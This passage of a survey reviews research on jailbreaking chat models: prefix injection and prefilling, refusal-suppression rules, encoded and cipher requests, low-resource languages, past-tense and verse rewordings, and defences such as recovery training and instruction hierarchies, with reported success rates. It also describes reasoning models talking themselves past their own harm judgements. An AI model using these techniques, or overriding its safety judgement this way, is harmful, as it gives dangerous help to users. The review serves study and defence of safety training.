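The zeros for Claude don't show whether it would still have refused after an agreeable opening. In a transcript that the paper reproduces, Claude ignored the instruction and began with an apology, so the opening could not influence the rest of its reply. In the invented example's terms, *a* was close to zero and *c* remained unknown. Measuring *c* requires inserting the opening directly into Claude's reply, which the Berkeley tests did not allow.

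### Safety training in the first few tokens

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how far into a reply the effect of safety training extends. They compared the pretrained (base) and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, since both companies had published the weights of both versions. Their requests came from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

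"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that refusals were highly uniform. The Llama chat model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests, and Gemma's chat model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal and let them continue. Without those words, Llama's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma's to 85.4%. The most effective refusal opening cut these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, and other openings cut them to between 2.7% and 16.4%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin.

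To find out whether existing safety training works in this way, the researchers took a harmful answer to each request and gave it, one token at a time, to both the chat model and the base model. At each position *k* they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using KL divergence, the measure of difference that also appears in the RLHF formula:

*D*(*k*) = KL( chat model's prediction ‖ base model's prediction ), given the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer

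The chat model's predictions differed greatly from the base model's for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much less afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

One explanation is the way developers train models. In one common stage, the model imitates replies written by people, and nobody naturally writes a reply that begins to give dangerous instructions and then refuses. RLHF rewards the model for replies it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has nothing to correct later in the reply. In the extreme case, the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0, but the rest would follow with a probability of 1 if that token were supplied. The whole answer then has a probability of 0, so the model passes any test that starts from a plain request.

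The researchers next tested prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic's API offered it for Claude as a way to steer replies. The attack success rate against the Llama chat model was 42.1% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0% with 40 tokens. Even then, about four in ten continuations fell short of the top harm score, so the model did not behave entirely like one without safety training.

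Fine-tuning, in which a user continues to train a finished model on new examples, gave further support. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and its predictions changed most in the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a training rule that kept the model's predictions close to the original model's, mainly for the first five tokens. The rate ended at 4.6%, against 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. If safety training affected all parts of a reply equally, protecting the first few tokens would not have helped so much.

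*Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025), an article from Princeton, where several of the researchers worked, brought the claim to a wider audience in stronger terms, describing the discovery of "a universal weakness in AI chatbots". Qi and colleagues had measured two small model families. They chose them because, among open models, their safety training was closest to what companies use for their leading products. That is a reasonable argument, but they did not test those products.

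### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues' proposed remedy follows from the diagnosis. They wrote training examples, which they call safety recovery examples, in which the model's reply starts as a harmful answer and then breaks off into a refusal. The text is deliberately incoherent, since people would rarely write it and the model would rarely produce it unprompted.

The researchers made 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws, the refusal came straight after the request, as usual. In the other half, it came after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* chosen at random between 1 and 100. They mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the Llama chat model's original replies, to keep the model useful. They then trained that model further on this mixture and repeated the attacks.

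| Attack on HEx-PHI requests | Original Llama chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Reply begins with 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Reply begins with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, a string that a program searches for to make an agreeable opening likely | 36.5% | 18.4% |
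| Changed settings for how the software picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model.

Recovery training worked best against the attack that most resembled its training examples. The prefilled openings in the test were no longer than 40 tokens, and training had covered up to 100. Against optimised suffixes, which the training examples did not contain, recovery training halved the success rate on one set of requests and cut it from 65.6% to 19.0% on another, but many attacks still succeeded. The recovery-trained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues, who had tried the defence on only one model, warn that attackers may adapt to it.

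Wei and colleagues explained prefix injection by competing objectives, one of the two Berkeley hypotheses, and argued that the cause was the training objective, not the amount of data. Yet training on 256 examples of a new kind cut the success rate of prefilled openings from more than half to less than 5%, with hardly any change in usefulness. This suggests that much of the weakness came from a gap in earlier safety data, which had included no replies that began badly. Pretraining is still part of the explanation, because it pushes the model to continue a text consistently when it reaches that gap. But more examples of refusal seem able to settle this conflict, provided that they include replies that begin badly.

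### Later tests of deeper training

*Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025) examines what happens inside a model as a harmful reply grows longer. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that try to tell harmful from harmless text using only the model's internal activity. Probes on the words of the reply gave a weak signal. When the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn in a chat, probes at those markers gave a strong signal, which became clearer as the harmful reply got longer.

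The model therefore has the information it would need to stop complying, and more of it as the reply goes on, but doesn't express it in the middle of a reply. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of training, because safety training almost always shows the model refusing at the start of a turn. It also suggests that developers could repair the problem without new recovery examples, by using the inserted markers to check a reply at any depth. The check would have to run while the model writes, so anyone running an open model on their own computer could leave it out.

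*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether a different order of training produces deeper effects. It compares standard direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, with Staged-Competence, which divides the training into stages. Over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe replies, staged training suppressed the tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO on all three models tested. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 with DPO to 9.0 with staged training, on the paper's scale. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilled openings better.

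These figures show that researchers could still use a standard training method as an example of shallow alignment as late as May 2026, and that more than one kind of training can deepen alignment. The 200 replies came from the same kind of data as the training set, so the depth measurement doesn't show whether the suppression holds for unfamiliar requests. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement on a company's closed models, because it requires the probability that the model gives to each token of a reply it did not generate.

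### Unfinished sentences

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, July 2026) examines the difficulty of covering unfamiliar cases. Kim, Park and Choi studied requests that stop mid-sentence with a phrase leading into an answer, so that the model completes the sentence instead of replying to a question. As with prefix injection, a refusal would be out of place at the point where the model takes over.

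The researchers wrote 210 forbidden questions on seven subjects and combined them with nine kinds of leading phrase. They tested open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every model gave harmful text more often after an unfinished request than after a complete question, although the newer models did so less often in both cases. When a model refused, it usually finished the sentence first. Phrases that introduced a method or a numbered procedure worked best, while hypothetical phrases and phrases that began a correction led to harmful text less often than complete questions did. The researchers had predicted that a phrase would work better the less naturally a refusal could follow it.

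A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, scored each reply for harm between 0 and 1, and Kim and colleagues counted any score above 0 as a success. Qi and colleagues had counted only the top score on a five-point scale. The two papers' success rates are therefore not comparable, and Kim and colleagues' rate includes replies that Qi and colleagues would not have counted.

Kim and colleagues then tried to train the weakness away. They used three kinds of leading phrase to teach a Llama model to break off mid-sentence and refuse. Phrases that introduced a method became much less effective, but the other kinds used in training hardly changed. Of the kinds left out of training, numbered procedures also became less effective, while the rest changed little and several became slightly more effective. Although the researchers had trained the model on unfinished requests, it improved more on complete questions.

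The model may have learned to recognise a distinctive phrase rather than the general situation of being led into a harmful sentence. Common phrases that also appear in innocent text gave it nothing distinctive to learn. Qwen3 4B tends to respond to a harmful request by reinterpreting it in a harmless way, without explicitly refusing. The same training made it refuse sooner, but its writing deteriorated and it produced harmful text more often.

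This seems to conflict with the success of the recovery examples. A plausible reason is that Qi and colleagues used more varied training text. They cut harmful answers at random points across a range of a hundred tokens, so no single phrase could serve as a signal, whereas Kim and colleagues used a few set phrases. The models, the scoring and the place of the unfinished text also differed, so only an experiment that varied one factor at a time could show which difference mattered. Kim and colleagues call for tests on more kinds of phrase and more kinds of harmful content.

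Kim and colleagues also identified units inside a model whose activity rose when it ended a sentence, and doubled that activity. The model then refused sooner and wrote less harmful text. When they quadrupled it, the model refused less and produced unrelated text. They say their method does not establish exactly what the units do.

### Credit for the discovery, the explanation and the repair

Hobbyists have the earliest dated claim to the discovery. A prompt telling the model how to begin its reply appeared on Reddit about seven months before Wei and colleagues at Berkeley published an explanation, and by April 2023 the most popular prompts on Jailbreak Chat used the technique. Wei and colleagues also ran the first controlled comparison in this line of work, though it was small. Qi and colleagues made the explanation more precise by showing where in a reply safety training takes effect.

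Claude v1.3 refused every request under prefix injection in May 2023, before the explanation was public, so it is hard to credit the explanation for that repair. Anthropic had apparently trained the model against harmful role play, and the villainous tone of the opening may have triggered that training. If so, the company blocked one style of opening and may not have changed how the model continues after a polite one. Qi and colleagues published a repair that targets the underlying weakness, but they demonstrated it on a single 7-billion-parameter model. Two years later, Kim and colleagues could still get open models from three companies to finish a harmful sentence before refusing.

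## Refusal suppression and the conflict between instructions

Unlike prefix injection, which specifies how the model begins its reply, refusal suppression specifies what the model must leave out. The user forbids it from apologizing, giving warnings, mentioning law or ethics, or saying that it can't help. Each rule would be reasonable in other contexts. For example, someone who wants a short recipe may well ask for no disclaimers.

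The earliest dated public example found so far is again DAN, from December 2022, which included a rule against telling the user that something could not be done. By April 2023, AIM banned apologies and any mention that a request was illegal or unethical. Both prompts combined such rules with a character, so a hobbyist who saw one succeed could not tell how much the rules contributed. Wei and colleagues tested a list of rules without a character.

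### A list of rules and its opposite

At the start of a reply, a model divides its probability among the possible openings. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% goes to the usual apologies, 8% to refusals in other words and 2% to the start of an answer. Instruction tuning has trained the model to follow rules about wording, so a ban on apologies might make those openings twenty times less likely. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 100%, the apologies have 31%, the other refusals 55% and the answer 14%. An answer is now about seven times as likely, although the ban adds no information about the request or the harm it could do. If the reply opens with the start of an answer, the model tends to continue it, as with prefix injection. The trick often fails because the model can still refuse in words that the rules don't cover.

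Wei and colleagues tested the rules on their 32 curated requests, first as written and then inverted. The table shows how many requests each model answered.

| Model | Request alone | Rules against refusing | Rules inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 (3%) | 8 (25%) | 0 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0 | 5 (16%) | 0 |

This is stronger evidence than their test of prefix injection, because the two openings in that test differed in more than whether they expressed agreement. The inverted rules cover the same subject as the originals but give opposite instructions, so the comparison rules out the explanation that any list of rules about wording would distract the model from refusing.

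The results are also easier to interpret because no request succeeded under the inverted rules, so every success under the original rules is a difference between the two. If the direction of the rules made no difference, GPT-4's eight successes would all occur under the same set of rules about one time in 128, and Claude's five about one time in 16. The effect appeared in both models, whereas Claude had refused every request under prefix injection.

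The inverted rules may have encouraged refusal, which would make their score of zero easy to beat. The plain request is a fairer baseline. With the refusal-suppression rules, GPT-4 answered eight harmful requests, compared with one when asked plainly, and Claude answered five, compared with none. Rules about wording therefore change whether a model refuses, but the replies alone can't show whether the model still detected the harm in a request it answered.

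### Harm and refusal inside the model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied that question in three open chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the markers that the chat software adds between the request and the reply.

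Leaving out those markers lowered the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3.

When the models answered a harmful request, their activity at the end of the request resembled their activity for harmful requests they refused, but at the end of the markers it resembled their activity for harmless requests they answered. The pattern was reversed for harmless requests they mistakenly refused.

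The researchers then subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction". They built a refusal direction in the same way, using refused and accepted requests at the later point. At the best layer, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

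Since both directions can produce a refusal, the researchers needed a task in which they would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which sounds like a refusal but was the correct answer. This is good evidence that the two directions play different roles in the model, because the researchers changed its internal activity directly and saw different results.

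They next measured both signals in jailbreaks that used optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording or ready-made templates wrapped around the request. Suffixes and templates generally weakened the refusal signal, but the harm signal sometimes stayed high. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harm signal too, so the model treated the reworded request as harmless.

A detector built from the harm signal gives a rough idea of how often that signal survived. It flagged all of the successful template jailbreaks on the two Llama models but only 53.5% of those on Qwen2, where it caught 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks. The division between jailbreaks that weaken refusal and jailbreaks that disguise harm therefore holds for the Llama models but not for Qwen2.

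Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger models. They also didn't test refusal suppression on its own. The closest later evidence is in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), which found that role play also left the harm signal strong at the request but weakened the refusal signal where the reply begins.

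### Reasoning that talks itself into an answer

Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes part of the process readable. In October 2025, Mao, Zhang and colleagues published *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, in which they tested several open reasoning models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public benchmark. They divided each chain into three stages, which were noticing a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. They used one model to judge whether the final answer was harmful and another to judge whether the chain had identified the risk.

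In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the model had identified the harm in its chain of thought but overrode that judgement in a later step. For DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, the figure was 93.7%. The researchers call this pattern "self-jailbreak" and sorted the cases into three types.

- **Warning** (57% to 59% of cases, depending on the model): the reasoning concludes that a disclaimer will make the answer acceptable.
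- **Benign reframing** (37% to 41%): the reasoning supposes an innocent purpose, such as study.
- **Logical fallacies** (2% to 5%): the reasoning gets tangled in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt.

Hobbyists' forum prompts banned warnings and apologies, as if both were parts of a refusal. In these reasoning models, however, a warning usually replaced a refusal, and the harmful answer followed anyway.

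Most of the labels came from other models, although two human experts checked 200 samples and their judgements correlated with the judge model's at 0.83 to 0.89. A written chain may also leave out some of what determined the answer. Mao and colleagues did more than read the chains, though. They rewrote the faulty steps and trained the models on the corrected versions. On WildJailbreak, the rate of harmful answers from Qwen3-32B fell from 35.2% to 3.2%. Its score on a mathematics competition stayed about the same (81.7% before, 82.1% after), and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 65.7% to 62.4%. An existing safety method cut harmful answers to 7.3% but lowered the mathematics score by ten points. This suggests that the overriding steps matter, since correcting them worked at least as well as broader safety training and did less harm to the model's other abilities.

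### Does "competing objectives" explain this?

Wei and colleagues' hypothesis is about why jailbreaks work, but one of its consequences can be checked against the internal measurements. If a jailbreak worked by hiding a request's harm from the model, the harm signal should fall along with the refusal signal. For many suffix and template jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell but the harm signal did not, which is consistent with a conflict between goals.

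The measurements don't show what weakened the refusal signal. An instruction against refusing could have done so, as could mismatched generalization, if the model recognised the harm but had never learned to refuse requests in that format. A direct test would apply the Berkeley rules, and their inverted version, to a model with open weights and measure both signals. Repeating the test on versions of the model with more and less instruction tuning would show whether better instruction following makes the rules more effective. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues ran such a test.

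"Competing objectives" describes the pattern of refusal suppression well, but the cause is unproven. The hypothesis fits self-jailbreak in reasoning models less well, and mostly names the behavior without explaining it. These models' chains of thought are mainly about what the user probably wants and whether a disclaimer is enough. That can be called a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but the phrase gives no reason to expect warnings to outnumber innocent explanations, and it doesn't help a developer find which step to correct.

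### Ranking the instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, argued that models often gave text from an application's developer the same priority as text from a user or a web page. It proposed ranking system messages first, user messages second and the output of tools such as web search last. A model should follow lower instructions that fit the higher ones and ignore those that conflict with them. If it can't continue without breaking a higher instruction, it should refuse.

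*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies an instruction, from the instruction hierarchy, which concerns which instruction takes priority when two conflict. In these terms, refusal suppression exploits a model that follows instructions well but ranks them poorly.

To teach the ranking, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated conversations. For compatible instructions, they split a request into pieces at different levels and trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to reply as if the lower instruction weren't there. They left jailbreaks out of the training to see whether it would carry over to them, and report that robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30%. The model also refused some harmless requests.

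The exclusion wasn't quite complete. As an example of a conflict in which the model should refuse, the paper gives a user who tells the model that it is now DAN, so the training data apparently included the hobbyists' character under another heading.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks don't fit the scheme easily. A jailbreak attacks behaviour that the model learned in training, so there is often no earlier instruction for it to contradict. The developer can supply one by writing the safety policy into the system message.

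Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, state the rule formally, for a ranking that now has a separate level for developers between system and user. Let *B*₀ be all possible replies, and let *Cᵢ* be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the highest. Then

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if the two sets overlap, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ if they don't

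Suppose the system message forbids instructions for making a weapon, and a user asks for them and tells the model not to apologise. Many permitted replies contain no apology, so the model follows that rule. Since no permitted reply contains the weapon instructions, it ignores that request and should decline without apologising. This result depends on applying the formula to each of the user's instructions separately, as the paper's explanation does. If the formula treated the user's whole message as a single set, the model would also ignore the harmless rule about apologies.

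### What 127 paid testers could still do

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. They left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because judging them takes another model, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Instead they used rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN or never using a particular word. For each rule, an attacking model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it.

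A model can score well on such tasks by refusing everything that looks suspicious. The training set therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. A model trained without these requests scored 0.613 for helpfulness on safety tests, compared with 0.773 for a model trained on the full set.

In March 2026 the researchers reported a test in which 127 remote workers in the United States tried to make the models break the same kinds of rules and could refine their attacks as they went. Each worker attempted ten combinations of system and task. For each combination, the researchers set aside $30 per worker and split the total among those who succeeded, so harder tasks paid each successful worker more and workers had little reason to share their methods.

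| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Share of tasks in which the tester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after hierarchy training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| The same, with a second copy checking each reply | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

The testers made more attempts against the trained model and succeeded about a third as often, so the improvement didn't come from testers giving up early. But they were trying to extract a PIN or a banned word, so the results don't show how often they would have obtained dangerous information. The nearest evidence is a separate test on OpenAI's own collection of difficult conversations. With a safety policy in the system message, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

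Training lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66% on questions typical of ChatGPT use. Its robustness to conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 0.86, while its robustness to conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

The defence also weakened when Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed with training. The second copy that checked replies slowed this climb but did not stop it. In ordinary tests with fixed attacks, such extra safeguards had added little to the trained model and sometimes made it worse, so a developer who relied on those tests might have dropped a defence that helps against an adaptive attacker.

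Long conversations are harder still, because many harmless turns may separate a rule from the message that contradicts it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) tests reasoning models on these conflicts, since most earlier tests had put the two instructions close together. Ranking instructions also doesn't help when a model wrongly reasons that the user is probably a student, because that error involves no conflict between instructions. In August 2026, the *AI Security Leaderboard* still recommended hierarchy training to keep users' instructions from suppressing refusals, and suggested also training models to reason explicitly about conflicting instructions before they act.

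## Encoded requests that safety training did not cover

Encoded requests are the clearest test case for mismatched generalization. The user writes a request in a cipher, a code or another rare form that the model can still read, hoping that safety training covered only the ordinary version. Prefix injection and refusal suppression instead leave the request easily readable and add instructions to it.

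### The first public codes

Two of the public posts that Wei and colleagues cite used this trick: Boaz Barak's March 2023 tweet about Morse code and the Reddit post about splitting sensitive words. Both methods change the usual form of words that a model has learned to react to.

No forum post about Base64 dated before the Berkeley paper has turned up so far, although one may well exist. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) credited Morse code to Barak, and Base64 and ROT13 to the Berkeley paper. Hobbyists therefore have a weaker claim to this trick than to prefix injection. Barak worked at a university, and Jailbreak Chat contained almost no encoded requests, probably in part because they were less convenient. People can paste a persona prompt in front of any question, but they have to encode each new request and often decode the reply.

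### Reading a request without refusing it

An encoded request has to clear three hurdles before it does the attacker any good:

P(useful forbidden answer) = *u* × *s* × *q*

Here *u* is the chance that the model understands the request, *s* is the chance that it answers a request it understands, and *q* is the chance that the answer is good enough to use. Pretraining largely determines *u*. Safety training lowers *s*, but reliably only for requests that resemble its examples. Mismatched generalization predicts that encoded requests will get past safety training when *u* and *s* are both high, but not when the model cannot read the code. Most papers report an attack success rate that reflects *u* and *s* but gives little information about *q*.

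Wei and colleagues sent their 32 curated requests in Base64 and asked for replies in Base64. GPT-4 answered 11 of them (34%) and Claude v1.3 answered 12 (38%). GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 29 (91%). Claude's result is the most informative because the same model refused every request under prefix injection and AIM.

When the researchers encoded only the request and let GPT-4 reply normally, it answered three requests (9%). A result this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 128 if those three were among the original eleven, and about one time in 17 if the two sets didn't overlap. The form of the reply therefore probably mattered, although the researchers found that encoding the request mattered more.

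Gaps in the inputs that safety training covered can't explain this difference, because the input was equally strange in both versions. The demand for a Base64 reply works much like refusal suppression because it rules out the usual English apology. The full attack therefore relied on two mechanisms.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* calls these two sides input and output mismatched generalization. The distinction matters for defence because a developer can decode or translate a message before the model sees it, but this does little when the weakness lies in the text that the model generates.

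### Ciphers and the better reader

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the weakness extended to other codes. They took 199 harmful requests in each of 11 subject areas from a Chinese safety benchmark and tried them in Chinese and English on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Besides encoding each request, their prompts gave the model a role, explained the code and included examples of unsafe replies. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was unsafe, and on the crime requests its judgments matched those of human checkers 96.3% of the time.

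With the most effective code for English, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 72.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 23.7%. With the most effective code for Chinese, the rates were 45.2% and 17.4%. The table covers the English crime requests. To measure "readable", people checked 50 replies per method and counted those that were natural and relevant.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo: readable | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe | GPT-4: readable | GPT-4: unsafe |
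|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed alphabet | 0% | not reported | 24% | not reported |
| Morse code | 0% | not reported | 86% | 55.3% |
| Shifted alphabet | 0% | not reported | 94% | 73.4% |
| Numeric character codes | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| Plain language, with only a claim that it is code | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |
| Plain request with the unsafe examples | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |

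GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to requests in numeric codes far more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because it could read the codes more often. Dividing the share of unsafe replies by the share of readable ones gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4. This estimate is rough because the samples differ in size, but it suggests that the two models were similarly likely to answer unsafely once they understood a request (*s*), and that GPT-4 was about twice as likely to understand one (*u*). Ciphers that Yuan and colleagues invented, which could not have been in the pretraining data, did not work. This supports the idea that models learn to read codes during pretraining.

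The fifth row of the table doesn't fit the hypothesis well. The researchers told the model that the conversation was in code but wrote everything in plain language, and GPT-4 gave about as many unsafe replies as it did under the real ciphers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models may have a "secret cipher" of their own, which such a prompt brings out. A simpler explanation is that the role and the unsafe examples together caused most of the unsafe replies. The examples alone drew unsafe replies only 1% of the time, so the role seems to have mattered a great deal. These experiments show that a stronger model can be misled through more kinds of code, but they don't show how much the code itself contributes.

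### Languages with little safety data

Translation allows a cleaner test, because a translated request needs no role or examples. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (October 2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the replies back. They divided the languages into three groups of four, according to how much text in each language is available for training models. They counted a group as successful on a request if GPT-4 answered any of its four translations. They also ran four of the Berkeley jailbreaks on the same requests.

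| Method on GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| English, unchanged | 1.0% |
| Any of four widely used languages | 11.0% |
| Any of four languages with moderate data | 21.9% |
| Any of four rare languages | 79.0% |
| AIM | 55.8% |
| Refusal suppression | 11.9% |
| Prefix injection | 2.5% |
| Base64 | 0.2% |

The 79% figure is based on four tries at each request, while the Berkeley jailbreaks had one each. The best single rare language scored 53%, slightly below AIM. The comparison between language groups is fair, however, because each had four tries, and the difference is large. OpenAI's safety training had carried over well from English to other widely used languages but poorly to rare ones.

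Pretraining also included little text in the rare languages, which limited the attack. In two of the four languages, about two-thirds of GPT-4's replies were unclear. It sometimes just identified the language or translated the message into English, and in one case it misread a request for a hacking "script" as being about a theatre play. Even the clear answers were less detailed than those under AIM. A language is useful to an attacker only if the model can answer in it and safety training has neglected it. Few languages meet both conditions, but more will as models get better at rare languages, unless safety training improves as well.

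In the last row of the table, the June version of GPT-4 answered one of 520 Base64 requests, whereas an earlier version had answered 11 of 32 in the Berkeley tests. Yong and colleagues guess that OpenAI had added safeguards against Base64 and prefix injection. The 520 requests differ from the 32 and are blunt, which may make them easier for a model to recognise, but that alone can't explain a fall from 34% to nearly zero. Any such safeguards apparently didn't cover other codes, since Yuan and colleagues got their results from the same June version. The comparison is imperfect because their prompts also included a role and examples.

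### Questions about the past

Unlike Base64 and rare languages, the past tense is very common in pretraining data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any of them drew a harmful answer.

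With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of those reworded in the past tense. A single rewording was enough for 57%. Under a stricter judge that required specific details, the 88% fell to 65%. With GPT-4 as judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0% to 53%, and Meta's small Llama 3 model, given a system prompt that encourages refusal, rose from 0% to 27%. The future tense worked less well, with 61% for GPT-4o and only 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

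Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for the difference between tenses. The safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat questions about history as less harmful. Only the first explanation involves a gap in coverage. The second resembles the effect of some persuasive rewordings, which weakened the signal of harm inside open models. The researchers favour the first explanation and classify past-tense rewording as mismatched generalization. They note that refusal training does carry over between languages and to some encodings, and they conjecture that a model represents the same idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses.

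The researchers tested a remedy by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, along with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tried the other 50 requests and checked how often the model refused harmless questions on similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense requests answered | Harmless questions refused |
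|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples closed the gap for requests that the model had not seen in training, as mismatched generalization predicts. But extra refusals would also correct a model that misjudged historical questions, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. At the 5% share, the model also refused more than a fifth of the harmless questions, although the researchers expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

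OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, answered 84% and 78% of the requests when they were put in the past tense, or 50% each according to the stricter judge. Summaries of their reasoning often flagged the request as possibly harmful, then justified answering it because it was about history. This resembles how the open reasoning models reasoned their way to an answer, and it favours the second explanation over the first, at least for these models. OpenAI also had a separate filter on incoming requests, which blocked 78% of the direct ones but only 27% of those in the past tense.

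Nobody has traced the past-tense trick to a forum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that an earlier academic multi-turn attack sometimes ended with a past-tense question, and they show that this step alone was often enough to jailbreak a model.

### Requests in verse

Poems appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's release-day collection from 2022, but the first large test of poetry as a jailbreak came three years later. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English or Italian and sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. The researchers give no rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so this figure has no baseline.

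In their second experiment, they had a DeepSeek model turn 1,200 requests from MLCommons, an industry group that runs a safety benchmark, into verse. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8.1% for the prose originals to 43.1% for the verse. The rise was much larger for some companies' models than for others.

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
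| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Three open models judged the replies by majority vote, and people labelled a sample of 600 as a check. The rubric counted a reply as unsafe if it merely went along with a harmful request, so these rates are weak evidence that the answers were useful. Bisconti and colleagues say their figures are probably a lower bound, but they cite evidence that model judges overcount harmful replies.

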